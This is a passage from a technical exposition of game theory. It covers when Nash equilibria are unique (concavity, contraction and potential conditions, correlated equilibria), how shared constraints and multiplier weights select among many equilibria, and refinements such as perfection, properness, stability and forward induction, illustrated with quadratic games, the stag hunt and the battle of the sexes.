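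Altman and colleagues give a less artificial example. Two players bid for a resource, and each pays their bid and receives a share equal to their bid divided by the total. This game has a unique equilibrium, but the matrix is not negative definite everywhere for any choice of weights. If player 2 bids nothing, player 1 gets the whole resource for any positive bid, so player 1's share has no curvature. When both bids are positive, the matrix is negative definite with equal weights. They prove uniqueness with a more general condition, in which they divide the bids by a function of the whole profile before comparing them.

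*The Game of Marginal Utilities* (Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky, 2026) avoids the difficulty in a related model. Players divide fixed budgets among several projects, and a player's return from each project depends on their share of the total investment in it. Each project also has some investment from outside the game, so a player's share always has some curvature. The paper verifies diagonal strict concavity with equal weights for any number of players and projects.

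### Best replies that form a contraction

The equilibrium is also unique if the best-reply map, whose fixed points are the equilibria, is a contraction. This means that the map always reduces the distance between two profiles by at least some fixed proportion. If there were two equilibria, the map would leave the distance between them unchanged, which a contraction cannot do. The equilibrium can be found by applying the map repeatedly, since repeated best replies converge to it from any starting point.

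*Teoria dei giochi* gives a sufficient condition for uniqueness with n players. Suppose player i's marginal payoff falls by at least τᵢ for each unit that i's own action rises, and changes by at most Lᵢ for each unit of distance that the others' actions move. Best replies form a contraction if Lᵢ is less than τᵢ/√(n − 1) for every player. In the quadratic game, the condition is that a and b both lie strictly between −1 and 1.

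With two players, the equilibrium can still be unique when one responds strongly, if the other responds weakly. *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best Response Maps* (2026) has a theorem that requires only that player 1's own curvature exceed the effect of player 2's action on player 1's marginal payoff multiplied by the steepness of player 2's best reply. In the quadratic game this means |ab| must be below 1, so the theorem covers a = 4 and b = 0.1. If both players start at 1 and take turns replying to each other's last action, with player 2 first, their actions go to (1, 0.1), then (0.4, 0.1), then (0.4, 0.04), and each action continues to shrink by a factor of 0.4 every two turns.

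With a = 4 and b = −4, repeated best replies do not settle. From (1, 1) the players go to (1, −1), then (−1, −1), then (−1, 1) and back to (1, 1). The only equilibrium is still (0, 0). Rosen's paper contains an adjustment process that does reach it, in which players change their actions gradually, in the direction that raises their own payoffs. If x changes at the rate −x + 4y and y at the rate −y − 4x, then x² + y² changes at the rate

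2x(−x + 4y) + 2y(−y − 4x) = −2(x² + y²),

so the players spiral in towards zero. As Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018), in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*, point out, Rosen's general result applies to a weighted version of this process, with suitably chosen weights.

The two conditions also give different results in games with more players. Suppose each of three players gets a payoff of −xᵢ²/2 − cxᵢ(xⱼ + xₖ). With c = 2, this is the game with thirteen equilibria described earlier. The contraction condition requires c to be between −1/2 and 1/2, but Rosen's test with equal weights is satisfied for any c between −1/2 and 1. If c is 0.8, the equilibrium is therefore unique, even though simultaneous best replies can overshoot it forever.

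Contraction arguments have the advantage of extending easily to other settings. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) applies one to games with private information, where the argument depends on how far a player's best reply moves when rivals change their strategies.

### Potential functions

Some games have a potential function, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Any action profile that maximises it is an equilibrium, because a deviation that raised a player's payoff would also raise the potential above its maximum.

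The quadratic game has a potential when a = b:

P(x, y) = −x²/2 − y²/2 + axy = (a − 1)(x + y)²/4 − (a + 1)(x − y)²/4.

The potential is strictly concave only when both squares have negative coefficients, which requires |a| < 1. Its only maximum is then at (0, 0), which is also the only equilibrium. When a = 1, the potential has a flat ridge along x = y, and every point on the ridge is an equilibrium.

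With a = 2, the potential is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The point (0, 0) is now a saddle. It is still an equilibrium because the potential falls if either player moves alone and can rise only if both move. Strict concavity of each player's payoff in their own action restricts the potential's curvature only along that player's axis, while uniqueness here depends on its curvature along the diagonals.

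Ui shows that a game's potential is strictly concave exactly when the game is diagonally strictly concave with equal weights. A strictly concave potential is therefore a special case of Rosen's condition, though it is often easier to check. When a and b differ but have the same sign, the game has no potential until player 2's payoffs are multiplied by a/b. For a = 4 and b = 0.1, this factor is 40, the weight used above.

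A strictly concave potential is not necessary for uniqueness. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan, in *Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Weighted Potential Games*, give conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium in some two-player games whose potential is not strictly concave.

### Correlated equilibrium

In the battle of the sexes, two players can let a coin they both see decide whose preferred outcome they play, which is a correlated equilibrium. In general, a mediator draws an action profile at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own action. This is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from any recommendation they receive. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's recommendation reveals nothing new about the others' actions.

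A game with one Nash equilibrium could have other correlated equilibria, so the players could still have several equilibria to choose between. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, showed that if a game has a smooth, strictly concave potential and compact, convex action sets, its only correlated equilibrium is for everyone to play the profile that maximises the potential. If the potential is concave but not strictly so, and payoffs are bounded, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of profiles that maximise it. In the quadratic game with a = b = 1, for example, any mixture of points at which x = y is a correlated equilibrium.

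Ui extended the uniqueness result to all games that satisfy Rosen's condition on compact sets of actions. Let s\* be the Nash equilibrium, and suppose the mediator sometimes recommends a different profile s. Each player could respond by moving slightly from the recommended action towards their part of s\*. Diagonal strict concavity implies that

Σᵢ rᵢ mᵢ(s)(sᵢ\* − sᵢ) > Σᵢ rᵢ mᵢ(s\*)(sᵢ\* − sᵢ) ≥ 0,

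where the last step holds because s\* is an equilibrium. The weighted sum of the players' gains from small moves of this kind, each made alone, is therefore positive. Averaged over everything the mediator might recommend, at least one player gains by disobeying. The quadratic game thus has a single correlated equilibrium whenever ab is below 1.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear the recommendation. A player who opts out has to choose one fixed action. Opting out is therefore less attractive than disobeying a particular recommendation, so more arrangements qualify as coarse correlated equilibria than as correlated equilibria.

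The quadratic game with a = b = 0.6 has a strictly concave potential. If a mediator tosses a fair coin and chooses (1, 1) on heads and (−1, −1) on tails, each player gets −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1. A player who opts out faces an opponent whose action averages zero, so the best fixed action is 0, which yields 0. Following the mediator is better, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play 1 knows that the other will also play 1 and would rather play 0.6, which yields 0.18.

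Both players also do better under this arrangement than in the only Nash equilibrium, where they get nothing. *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games* (2021) cites an earlier example with the same features, a game that meets Neyman's conditions but has a more efficient coarse correlated equilibrium.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, work out when this cannot happen. Their mediator might be a cartel or an online platform that acts for the players but cannot punish those who leave. A profile s\* is the only coarse correlated equilibrium if there are positive weights γᵢ such that

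Σᵢ γᵢ [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ)] < 0 for every profile s other than s\*.

Each term compares what a player gets at s with what they would get by switching alone to their part of s\*. If the sum is negative at every profile other than s\*, then under any arrangement that sometimes uses another profile, at least one player would do better by opting out and always playing sᵢ\*. Conversely, if a finite game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium and it is pure, the condition must hold. If that single equilibrium is not pure, exactly two players randomise, over two actions each, as in matching pennies.

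Their parking example shows why this condition is weaker than requiring each player to have an action that is best whatever the others do. Two drivers park on a circular road with ten spaces, and parking costs 5 each. An inspector starts at a random space, drives round and fines the first driver who hasn't paid. If neither pays, a driver parked just after the other on the inspector's route is fined only one time in ten, so paying is always the best choice only if the fine exceeds 50. But the inspector always fines someone if anyone hasn't paid, so with a fine above 10, two drivers who don't pay lose more between them than the 10 it would cost them both to pay. At least one of them would then do better by paying, so no mediator can get both to go along with not paying.

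In the quadratic game, weights that satisfy the inequality exist exactly when ab is below 1/4. If ab is 1/4 or more, the mediator can toss a coin between two suitable profiles with opposite signs. The earlier duopoly, in which two firms choose how much of the same good to produce, is on the boundary because each firm's best reply has a slope of −1/2. Its only Nash equilibrium is for each firm to produce 4 units and earn 16. If a coin decides which firm produces 5 units and which produces 3, each still earns 16 on average, and neither can earn more by choosing a fixed output instead.

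Strictly convex costs would remove this second arrangement. The game would then be strictly socially concave, a property that Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav defined in 2009. Strict social concavity requires the sum of all payoffs to be strictly concave in the whole action profile and each player's payoff to be convex in the others' actions. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that their inequality holds in every game with this property.

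The inequality also applies to the bidding game that failed Rosen's matrix test. In that game's equilibrium, both players bid 1/4 for a resource worth 1, and each gets a net payoff of 1/4. Both would gain if they agreed to bid less, but a mediator who cannot punish defectors cannot sustain the agreement. The same is true of any two-player contest for a fixed prize that has a strict equilibrium in pure strategies, provided each player's cost depends only on their own effort.

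The following table shows how far each condition reaches in the quadratic game.

| Condition | When it holds | a = b = 0.6 | a = 4, b = 0.1 | a = 4, b = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-payoff strict concavity | always | yes | yes | yes |
| Diagonal strict concavity, equal weights | \|a + b\| < 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Diagonal strict concavity, some weights | ab < 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction, two-player version | \|ab\| < 1 | yes | yes | no |
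| Strictly concave potential | a = b and \|a\| < 1 | yes | no | no |
| Strict social concavity | \|a + b\| < 1 | no | no | yes |
| Unique coarse correlated equilibrium | ab < 1/4 | no | no | yes |

### What uniqueness theorems do for selection

Uniqueness theorems identify games where equilibrium selection is unnecessary. If a game satisfies Rosen's condition, Nash's argument for a unique prediction applies to only one equilibrium, and a mediator's private recommendations cannot add another. If the coarse correlated equilibrium is also unique, the prediction still holds when players let an intermediary who cannot punish them for leaving choose for them.

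A game that fails these conditions may still have a single equilibrium, as the quadratic game with the added 4x does. If it has several, the theorems give no basis for selecting one over another. Finite games in which players can mix always fail Rosen's condition, because their expected payoffs are not strictly concave.

A potential function can have a highest point even when it is not concave. The stag hunt, for example, has a potential that is 1 when both hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare and 0 when they differ. This potential is highest at the hare equilibrium, where both hunters are worse off than at the stag equilibrium. Playing the profile with the highest potential would be a selection rule for this game, but the uniqueness theorems give the hunters no reason to follow it.

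## Why can a shared constraint bring many equilibria back?

In the games so far, each player could choose any of their actions whatever the others did. In a generalised Nash game, the actions open to one player depend on what the others do, for example because a limit applies to everyone's actions together. Polluters in one river basin may share a limit on emissions, as in a game that Krawczyk (2005) solves in *Coupled constraint Nash equilibria in environmental games*, and drivers may charge their electric cars from a supply too small for all of them.

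A profile is an equilibrium of such a game if it stays within the limit and no player can gain by changing only their own action while staying within it. This definition does not specify what stops players who choose simultaneously from exceeding the limit together. The methods in Flam and Ruszczynski (2008), *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, give each player some freedom but still need repeated coordination to reach equilibrium, because something has to enforce the constraint.

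Rosen's 1965 paper covers shared constraints, but its uniqueness result for them is weaker. Even when payoffs are diagonally strictly concave, a game with a shared constraint can have infinitely many equilibria.

### Dividing one unit

Two players choose nonnegative amounts x and y, with x + y at most 1. Player 1 gets −(x − 1)²/2 and player 2 gets −(y − 1)²/2, so each wants a whole unit, but they have only one to share. Neither payoff depends on the other player's action. The marginal payoffs, 1 − x and 1 − y, fall as the player's own action rises, so diagonal strict concavity holds for any positive weights. Without the limit on x + y, (1, 1) would be the only equilibrium.

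With the limit, player 1's payoff increases with x up to the highest value allowed, 1 − y, so player 1's best reply is 1 − y. Similarly, player 2's best reply is 1 − x. Both conditions mean x + y = 1, so every division of the unit from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is an equilibrium.

The earlier uniqueness proof fails here because it assumes that a player at one equilibrium can move a little towards their action in another. At (1/2, 1/2), player 1 would prefer to move towards 2/3, but the shared constraint prevents this unless player 2 first reduces their own action.

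The quadratic game with a = b = 1 also has a continuum of equilibria, but a slight change in one coefficient eliminates it. The continuum created by the shared constraint remains after small changes in the payoffs, because both players still want more than they can have, but it narrows as the limit rises above 1. With a limit of 1.5, the equilibria are the divisions that give each player between 0.5 and 1, and with a limit of 2, only (1, 1) is left.

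Altman, Datar and colleagues (2019), in *Normalized equilibrium in Tullock rent seeking game*, point out that a capacity limit can have the same effect on contests like the earlier bidding game, in which two players each bid 1/4 for a resource worth 1. Suppose a rule caps their total bids at 0.4. Every pair of bids that adds up to 0.4 is then an equilibrium, provided each bid is at least 0.16. The cap saves the players 0.1 between them, but it can still leave one of them worse off. At (0.24, 0.16), the second player's net payoff is 0.24, compared with 0.25 without the cap.

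### Multipliers as prices

At any division of the unit, if the limit were relaxed slightly, player 1 would gain 1 − x per unit of extra room. This gain is player 1's multiplier on the constraint, λ₁. Player 2's multiplier, λ₂, is 1 − y. If one player gets nothing, that player's multiplier can be higher than this. A multiplier is zero if the limit does not bind.

We can read a multiplier as a price. At (2/3, 1/3), λ₁ is 1/3 and λ₂ is 2/3. If the players faced no limit but player 1 paid 1/3 per unit and player 2 paid 2/3, they would still choose 2/3 and 1/3. The player with the smaller share faces the higher price because extra capacity is worth more to them.

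The definition of equilibrium does not link one player's multiplier to another's. Rosen added a link. Give each player a positive weight rᵢ. An equilibrium is normalised for these weights if there is a common value λ such that

λᵢ = λ/rᵢ for every player i.

A higher weight therefore means a lower price. In the example, the condition is r₁(1 − x) = r₂(1 − y), which together with x + y = 1 gives

x = r₁/(r₁ + r₂).

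The normalised equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2) when the weights are equal. When r = (2, 1), it is (2/3, 1/3) and λ is 2/3. The equilibrium depends only on the ratio of the weights.

Rosen proved that, for each choice of positive weights, a concave game with a compact, convex shared constraint has a normalised equilibrium, and that it has only one if the payoffs are diagonally strictly concave with those weights. The proof is close to the earlier one. If s is normalised for the weights r, and t is any other profile within the limit, then

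Σᵢ rᵢ mᵢ(s)(tᵢ − sᵢ) ≤ 0,

where mᵢ is again player i's marginal payoff. In the example, when both players get something, each rᵢmᵢ(s) equals λ, so the sum is λ times the change in total use, and the total cannot rise. A single player's term may be positive, but the earlier proof needs only the sum. Two equilibria that are normalised for the same weights would therefore contradict diagonal strict concavity. Two that are normalised for different weights would not, because their inequalities cannot simply be added together.

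In the example, every division is the normalised equilibrium for some weights except the two end points, where one player gets nothing. At (1, 0), player 1 has everything they want, so λ₁ is zero while λ₂ is positive, which no positive weights can produce. As r₁ grows, the equilibrium approaches (1, 0) but never reaches it. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, give the general result that, with a single shared constraint, an equilibrium is normalised for some weights if the constraint binds and every player's multiplier is positive.

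So Rosen's theorem turns the choice of an equilibrium into a choice of weights, which is no smaller a choice here.

### Multiplier bias

In a game without a shared constraint, the weights only help to prove uniqueness, and any weights that pass the test lead to the same equilibrium. With a shared constraint, the weights also help to select an equilibrium, according to Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025) in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*. They extend Rosen's results to games in which a player chooses a whole function, such as a schedule over time.

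Multiplying each player's payoff by a positive weight leaves the set of equilibria unchanged but changes which of them has equal multipliers. Bongarti and Hintermüller call this effect "multiplier bias".

They also state the direction of the bias. Suppose one player's weight rises while the others' stay the same, and diagonal strict concavity holds for both sets of weights. At the new equilibrium, that player's payoff is still rising in the direction their action has moved. In the example, when r goes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), player 1 moves from 1/2 to 2/3, where the marginal payoff is still 1/3. Player 1 is better off here, but might not be in games where payoffs depend on the others' actions, since those actions change too.

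Multiplier bias describes well how to reach a particular equilibrium, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

### Setting the weights through charges

A regulator could set the weights by fining players when the total exceeds the limit, at a rate of λ/rᵢ per unit of excess for player i. With r = (2, 1), the rates in the example are 1/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. Player 1's best reply is the larger of 1 − y and 2/3, and player 2's is the larger of 1 − x and 1/3. The only equilibrium is (2/3, 1/3), and nobody pays a fine.

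But the rates have to be exactly right. If both are 1, neither player wants to exceed the limit, and every division is an equilibrium again. If they add up to less than 1, the players exceed the limit. A regulator who wants to select an equilibrium this way therefore needs to know the payoffs well.

A seller can get the same result by charging buyers different prices, as Altman and colleagues show in their 2016 paper on the bidding game. If player 1 pays only half of their bid and player 2 pays in full, the only equilibrium has bids of 4/9 and 2/9, which give the players 2/3 and 1/3 of the resource. The paper's general result pairs the bidding game with a division game, whose payoffs for this resource are those of the example plus a constant. A buyer who pays 1/rᵢ of their bid therefore gets the share that the weights r would give them. The seller need not enforce a limit, because the shares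 always add up to one.

### Equal treatment

Most applied work uses equal weights. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, by Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), gives the usual reason, that players who contribute equally to the total should share the burden equally. According to *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025), equal multipliers have become so standard that many papers do not mention the assumption. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) reports that many numerical solvers also tend towards equal multipliers, even when nobody has imposed them.

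Equal multipliers have practical advantages. Altman, Datar and colleagues want a single price per unit because it makes billing simpler. The equilibrium can also be more efficient. In an example from Kulkarni (2019), *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, players share a fixed capacity and pay a reserve price for it. Each player's value per unit is constant, and the highest is 1. With equal multipliers, all the capacity goes to the players who value it most. In other equilibria, it can go to any player who values it at or above the reserve price, so a reserve price of 0.3 guarantees only 30 per cent of the maximum total value.

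But equal multipliers are meaningful only if the players' payoffs are in comparable units, and the units are arbitrary. If we double player 1's payoffs in the example, equal multipliers select (2/3, 1/3) instead of (1/2, 1/2). Hall and colleagues make this objection with two identical electric cars that share one unit of charge and pay a price that rises with total demand. The equilibria run from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182), and equal multipliers give each car half. Tripling the first car's costs does not change the set of equilibria, but equal multipliers then select about (0.659, 0.341).

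One proposal is to choose a fairness criterion openly and apply it to the whole set of equilibria. The table applies some of the proposed criteria to the division of one unit.

| Criterion | Original payoffs | Player 1's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal multipliers | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Highest total payoff | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Best outcome for the worse-off player | (1/2, 1/2) | (0.59, 0.41) |
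| Largest product of gains over (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The last row, Nash's bargaining solution, is the only one of the four that does not depend on the units, but it does depend on what the players would get if they failed to agree. The value in the table is for the case where both would get nothing. If player 1 would keep half a unit and player 2 would get nothing, the solution would be about (0.73, 0.27).

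Comparing payoffs makes more sense when they are profits in one currency, and equal multipliers then amount to a common price. Even then, there may be reasons to treat players differently. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) uses a parameter to divide responsibility for a shared constraint between two agents, where 0.5 splits it equally and other values split it unequally.

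### Flanders and Wallonia under one energy cap

Boucekkine, Krawczyk and Vallée (2008), in *Towards an understanding of tradeoffs between regional wealth*, studied how a government's choice of weights might affect two Belgian regions under a common limit on energy use. Around 2000, Flanders used 166 million barrels of oil equivalent and produced 773 euros of value per barrel, while Wallonia used 90 million and produced 588 euros per barrel. In the model, each region chooses its energy use to maximise its own revenue, and its output also benefits from the other region's energy use.

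With equal weights, the cap began to bind at 250 million barrels. Boucekkine and colleagues then kept Wallonia's weight at 1 and varied Flanders' weight from 1/3 to 3, so the charge on Flanders for exceeding the cap ranged from three times Wallonia's to a third of it. Raising Flanders' weight increased its share of the energy. National revenue was higher when the weights favoured Wallonia, even though it is the less efficient region, and both regions gained. In the division of one unit, by contrast, one player can gain only at the other's expense.

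The result depends on how much Flanders benefits from Wallonia's energy use. In the fitted model, a 1 per cent rise in Wallonia's energy use per worker raises Flanders' output by about 0.026 per cent, while the reverse effect is about 0.002 per cent. When the researchers reduced the first figure to 0.002 as well, favouring Wallonia no longer consistently raised national revenue. They fitted six parameters using four equations and did not claim that their values were the only plausible ones. The study is therefore weak evidence about Belgium, though it shows how much can depend on the weights.

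In *Can planners control competitive generators?*, Contreras, Krawczyk and Zuccollo (2008) describe choosing any weights, even equal ones, as a political decision. They modelled a cap of 2.19 million pounds a year on emissions from two electricity firms, which would emit 4.63 million without limits. With equal weights, the cap increased the market share of the firm with higher production costs. When they also limited one transmission line and gave the lower-cost firm a weight of 100 and the other a weight of 1, consumers gained slightly and the firms' total profits fell slightly.

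## Do refinements narrow the choice, and at what price?

Choosing weights selects an equilibrium using a judgement from outside the game, while refinements rule out equilibria by setting a stricter standard for rational play. Game theorists first sought refinements to eliminate equilibria that depend on empty threats.

### Threats and trembles

A firm is deciding whether to enter a town where a chain store has no competitors. If it enters, the store can start a price war or accept the loss of business. Reinhard Selten studied a game of this kind, and van Damme gives it these payoffs, the entrant's first:

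| | Fight | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

(Enter, Accept) is a strict equilibrium. (Stay out, Fight) is also an equilibrium, because the entrant expects a fight and the store loses nothing by planning one that never happens. But if the entrant came in, the store would get 1 by accepting and 0 by fighting, so the entrant has no good reason to believe the threat. Fighting is weakly dominated by accepting, which is never worse for the store and is better if the entrant comes in.

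In 1975 Selten proposed a test that treats perfect rationality as the limit of slightly imperfect rationality. A strategy profile s is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if some sequence of profiles that give every action positive probability converges to s, and each player's strategy in s is a best reply to every profile in the sequence.

Suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The store then expects 3(1 − ε) from fighting and 3(1 − ε) + ε from accepting. Accepting is better however small ε is, so (Stay out, Fight) is not perfect. The same calculation rules out the equilibria in which the store fights with probability at least 2/3, which is enough to keep the entrant out, so only (Enter, Accept) is left.

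Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium. In two-player games with simultaneous moves, the perfect equilibria are exactly those in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. The definition requires only that some sequence of trembles works. (Harsanyi and Selten's later theory uses one particular kind, in which all of a player's mistakes are equally likely.)

Ruling out empty threats can lead to advice that people find hard to accept. Suppose the store faces a different entrant in each of 20 towns in turn. It will accept entry in the last town, so fighting in the 19th cannot deter anyone, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Most people nevertheless expect the store to fight early entrants to scare off later ones. Selten concluded in 1978 that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance to actual behaviour.

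### Proper equilibrium

Another weakness of perfection is that adding a bad action can bring back a rejected equilibrium. For example, the entrant might have a third option, entering unprepared, which always gives it −1 and gives the store 2 for fighting and 1 for accepting. Staying out and ordinary entry are both always better for the entrant. But if the store thinks unprepared entry is a more likely mistake than ordinary entry, it should plan to fight, and (Stay out, Fight) is perfect again.

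Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) removes it by assuming that players take more care to avoid mistakes that reduce their payoffs more. If action a would give a player less than action b against the others' trembling strategies, the player may choose a at most ε times as often as b, where ε goes to zero. Against a store that fights, ordinary entry yields 0 and unprepared entry yields −1, so unprepared entry must be a much rarer mistake than ordinary entry, and the store should accept.

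Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is perfect. A proper equilibrium of a payoff table also leads to the same outcome as some credible plan in any sequential game with that table, so theorists can rule out empty threats without knowing the order of moves. Proper equilibrium requires an extra assumption about how people make mistakes, which is plausible but is not part of best-reply reasoning.

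### Why strict equilibria survive

In a strict equilibrium of a finite game, every deviation lowers the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. Small changes in the other players' probabilities change expected payoffs only slightly, so the equilibrium action remains the only best reply.

Perfection and properness eliminate none of the three equilibria in the stag hunt. Stag is the best reply when the other player chooses it with probability above 2/3, and hare is the best reply when that probability is below 2/3. The stag equilibrium therefore survives any probability of mistakes below 1/3, and the hare equilibrium any below 2/3, so both are perfect and proper. The mixed equilibrium is too, because it already gives both actions positive probability and both have the same expected payoff.

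Van Damme notes that a strict equilibrium passes every test of this kind that theorists had proposed. (Slight errors in what players know about the payoffs are a different matter, and can remove even some strict equilibria.)

Own-payoff strict concavity makes every equilibrium strict, so trembles are unlikely to narrow the choice much in the quadratic game, where a player's best response depends only on the other player's average action. With a = b = 2, suppose each player chooses 1 by mistake one time in a hundred. The equilibria at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) do not move, and the intended actions in the middle equilibrium shift from 0 to about −0.02.

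With a = b = 1, where every (c, c) is a strict equilibrium, trembles have a larger effect. If both players' mistakes average m, a player's best reply is (1 − ε) times the other's intended action plus εm, and the only solution is for both to choose m. Only (0.3, 0.3) survives when m = 0.3, and only (−0.8, −0.8) when m = −0.8. Strictness protects an equilibrium less here than in a finite game because other equilibria lie arbitrarily close. But every (c, c) still passes a test that requires an equilibrium to survive only some trembles, such as those averaging c.

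### Persistent and stable equilibria

Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet proposed persistent equilibrium in 1984 to rule out equilibria that are fragile in another way. They consider sets made up of a closed, convex range of strategies for each player. Such a set is absorbing if, for every profile in or sufficiently near the set, each player has a best reply inside it. A persistent equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that belongs to an absorbing set containing no smaller absorbing set.

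In the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are each absorbing on their own. The mixed equilibrium is not, because even a slight change in beliefs leaves only one action as a best reply. Any absorbing set that contains it must include every strategy, so that set is not minimal. Persistence therefore reduces the three equilibria to two. The same idea would remove (0, 0) from the quadratic game with a = b = 2, since best replies move away from it.

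Whether an equilibrium is persistent can depend on details that should not matter. In one of van Damme's examples, two players both get zero at one outcome. Replacing that outcome with a zero-sum game whose value is zero makes a non-persistent equilibrium persistent.

In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens set a more demanding standard, that solutions be robust to all small trembles, and found that a solution then has to be a set of equilibria. In their original definition, a closed set of equilibria is stable if every game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium near the set, and no smaller closed set within it has this property. The solution of the quadratic game with a = b = 1 would then be the whole line of equilibria, because trembles can lead to any point on it.

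In finite games, too, a refinement has to select sets of equilibria rather than single ones. Suppose player 1 can take 2 and end the game, or play a version of matching pennies that gives player 1 at most 1. Player 1 should take the 2, but player 2 still needs a plan in case player 1 does not. Deleting player 1's dominated strategies leaves player 2 with one action or the other, depending on the order of deletion, so any single recommendation would be arbitrary. The stable set contains two equilibria, one for each of player 2's actions, because at least one of those actions is a best reply whichever way player 1 trembles. Selecting a set instead of a single equilibrium matters little when every equilibrium in the set has the same outcome, as is usual in games without exceptional payoffs.

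Under the original definition, a stable set can omit a game's only equilibrium without empty threats, as Faruk Gul showed with a three-player game. Mertens later added a topological condition that prevents this. His stable sets are connected, so in the matching-pennies example the set also includes every mixture of player 2's two actions. Under either definition, each of the stag hunt's three equilibria is stable on its own.

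### Forward induction

Stability can still rule out an equilibrium that perfection and properness allow. Suppose player 1 can either take a payoff of 2, which leaves player 2 with nothing, or give it up and play the battle of the sexes with player 2. Player 2 sees which player 1 chose.

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the option** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Play, then opera** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
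| **Play, then football** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 takes the option because player 2 would go to the football. This equilibrium is proper. If player 2 is going to the football, player 1 loses less by giving up the option and going to the football than by giving it up and going to the opera. Player 2 can therefore expect player 1 to go to the football after giving up the option by mistake.

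But player 2 could also ask why a rational player would give up 2. Going to the football yields player 1 at most 1, so player 1 must be aiming for the 3 from the opera. Player 2 should therefore go to the opera, and player 1, foreseeing this, should give up the option, which leaves (3, 1) as the only outcome. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction, because player 2 interprets an earlier move as part of a sensible plan rather than a slip.

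If player 2 has the option instead and gives up the 2, player 2 must be aiming for the 3 from the football, so the outcome is (1, 3). The battle of the sexes itself is the same in both cases. Van Damme concludes that a theory that accepts forward induction has to admit both equilibria as solutions of the battle of the sexes and let the choice between them depend on the context. Harsanyi and Selten argue instead that a game should have the same solution whatever preceded it.

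Even an option that nobody uses can decide the outcome. Suppose player 1 may publicly destroy one unit of their own payoff before the battle of the sexes. Destroying it and then going to the football yields at most 0, while player 1 can guarantee 3/4 by keeping the unit and randomising. If player 1 destroys the unit, player 2 should therefore expect them to choose the opera, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2. Keeping the unit and going to the football yields at most 1, which is less than 2, so player 2 should also expect the opera if player 1 keeps the unit. Player 1 therefore keeps it and gets 3. Each step is valid, but the argument requires player 2 to draw a firm conclusion from something player 1 did not do.

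In the stag hunt, an outside option worth 3.5 to either hunter would lead both to hunt stag. A hare never yields more than 3, so a hunter who gave up the option would be expected to hunt stag, and the other would do the same. An option worth 2.5 would not support this inference, because a hunter who gave it up might be hoping to take a hare while the other hunts stag. Without an outside option, there is no earlier move from which to infer what a hunter plans to do.

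### The consistency theorem

Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996) proved in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency* that any solution concept that narrows down Nash equilibrium violates at least one of three simple requirements. A solution concept is a rule that assigns a set of strategy profiles to every game in some class.

*Non-emptiness* requires the set to contain at least one profile. *One-person rationality* requires that, in a game with a single player, the set contain only choices that give the highest payoff. *Consistency* requires that if some players commit to their parts of a solution and leave, the remaining players' parts are a solution of the smaller game they then face.

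Half of the proof is short. If all players but one commit to their strategies in a profile from the game's solution, then by consistency the remaining player's strategy solves the one-person game that is left. By one-person rationality, that strategy is a best reply. This holds for each player, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

The other half, as van Damme describes it, depends on embedding. For any Nash equilibrium of a game, one can build a larger game that has only one equilibrium and reduces to the original game and equilibrium when the added players commit to their equilibrium strategies. The larger game must have a solution, which can only be its single equilibrium. By consistency, the original equilibrium is then in the solution of the original game. Since this works for every equilibrium, the solution must contain them all.

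We can build such a game for the stag hunt by adding a gamekeeper who protects hares. If the gamekeeper stays at home, the hunters play the usual game. If the gamekeeper patrols, each hunter gets 1 for hunting stag and 0 for hunting hare, whatever the other does. The gamekeeper gets 0 for staying at home and, for patrolling, gets the number of hunters who hunt hare minus 1/2.

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag and the gamekeeper to stay at home. There is no other:

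- If the gamekeeper stays at home and the hunters play the hare equilibrium or the mixed one, the expected number of hare hunters is 2 or 2/3, so patrolling would pay more.
- If the gamekeeper always patrols, both hunters choose stag, so staying at home would pay more.
- The gamekeeper would randomise only if the expected number of hare hunters were exactly 1/2. At least one hunter would then expect the other to hunt stag with a probability of at least 3/4, and would hunt stag for certain. The other would reply by doing the same, which leaves no hare hunters.

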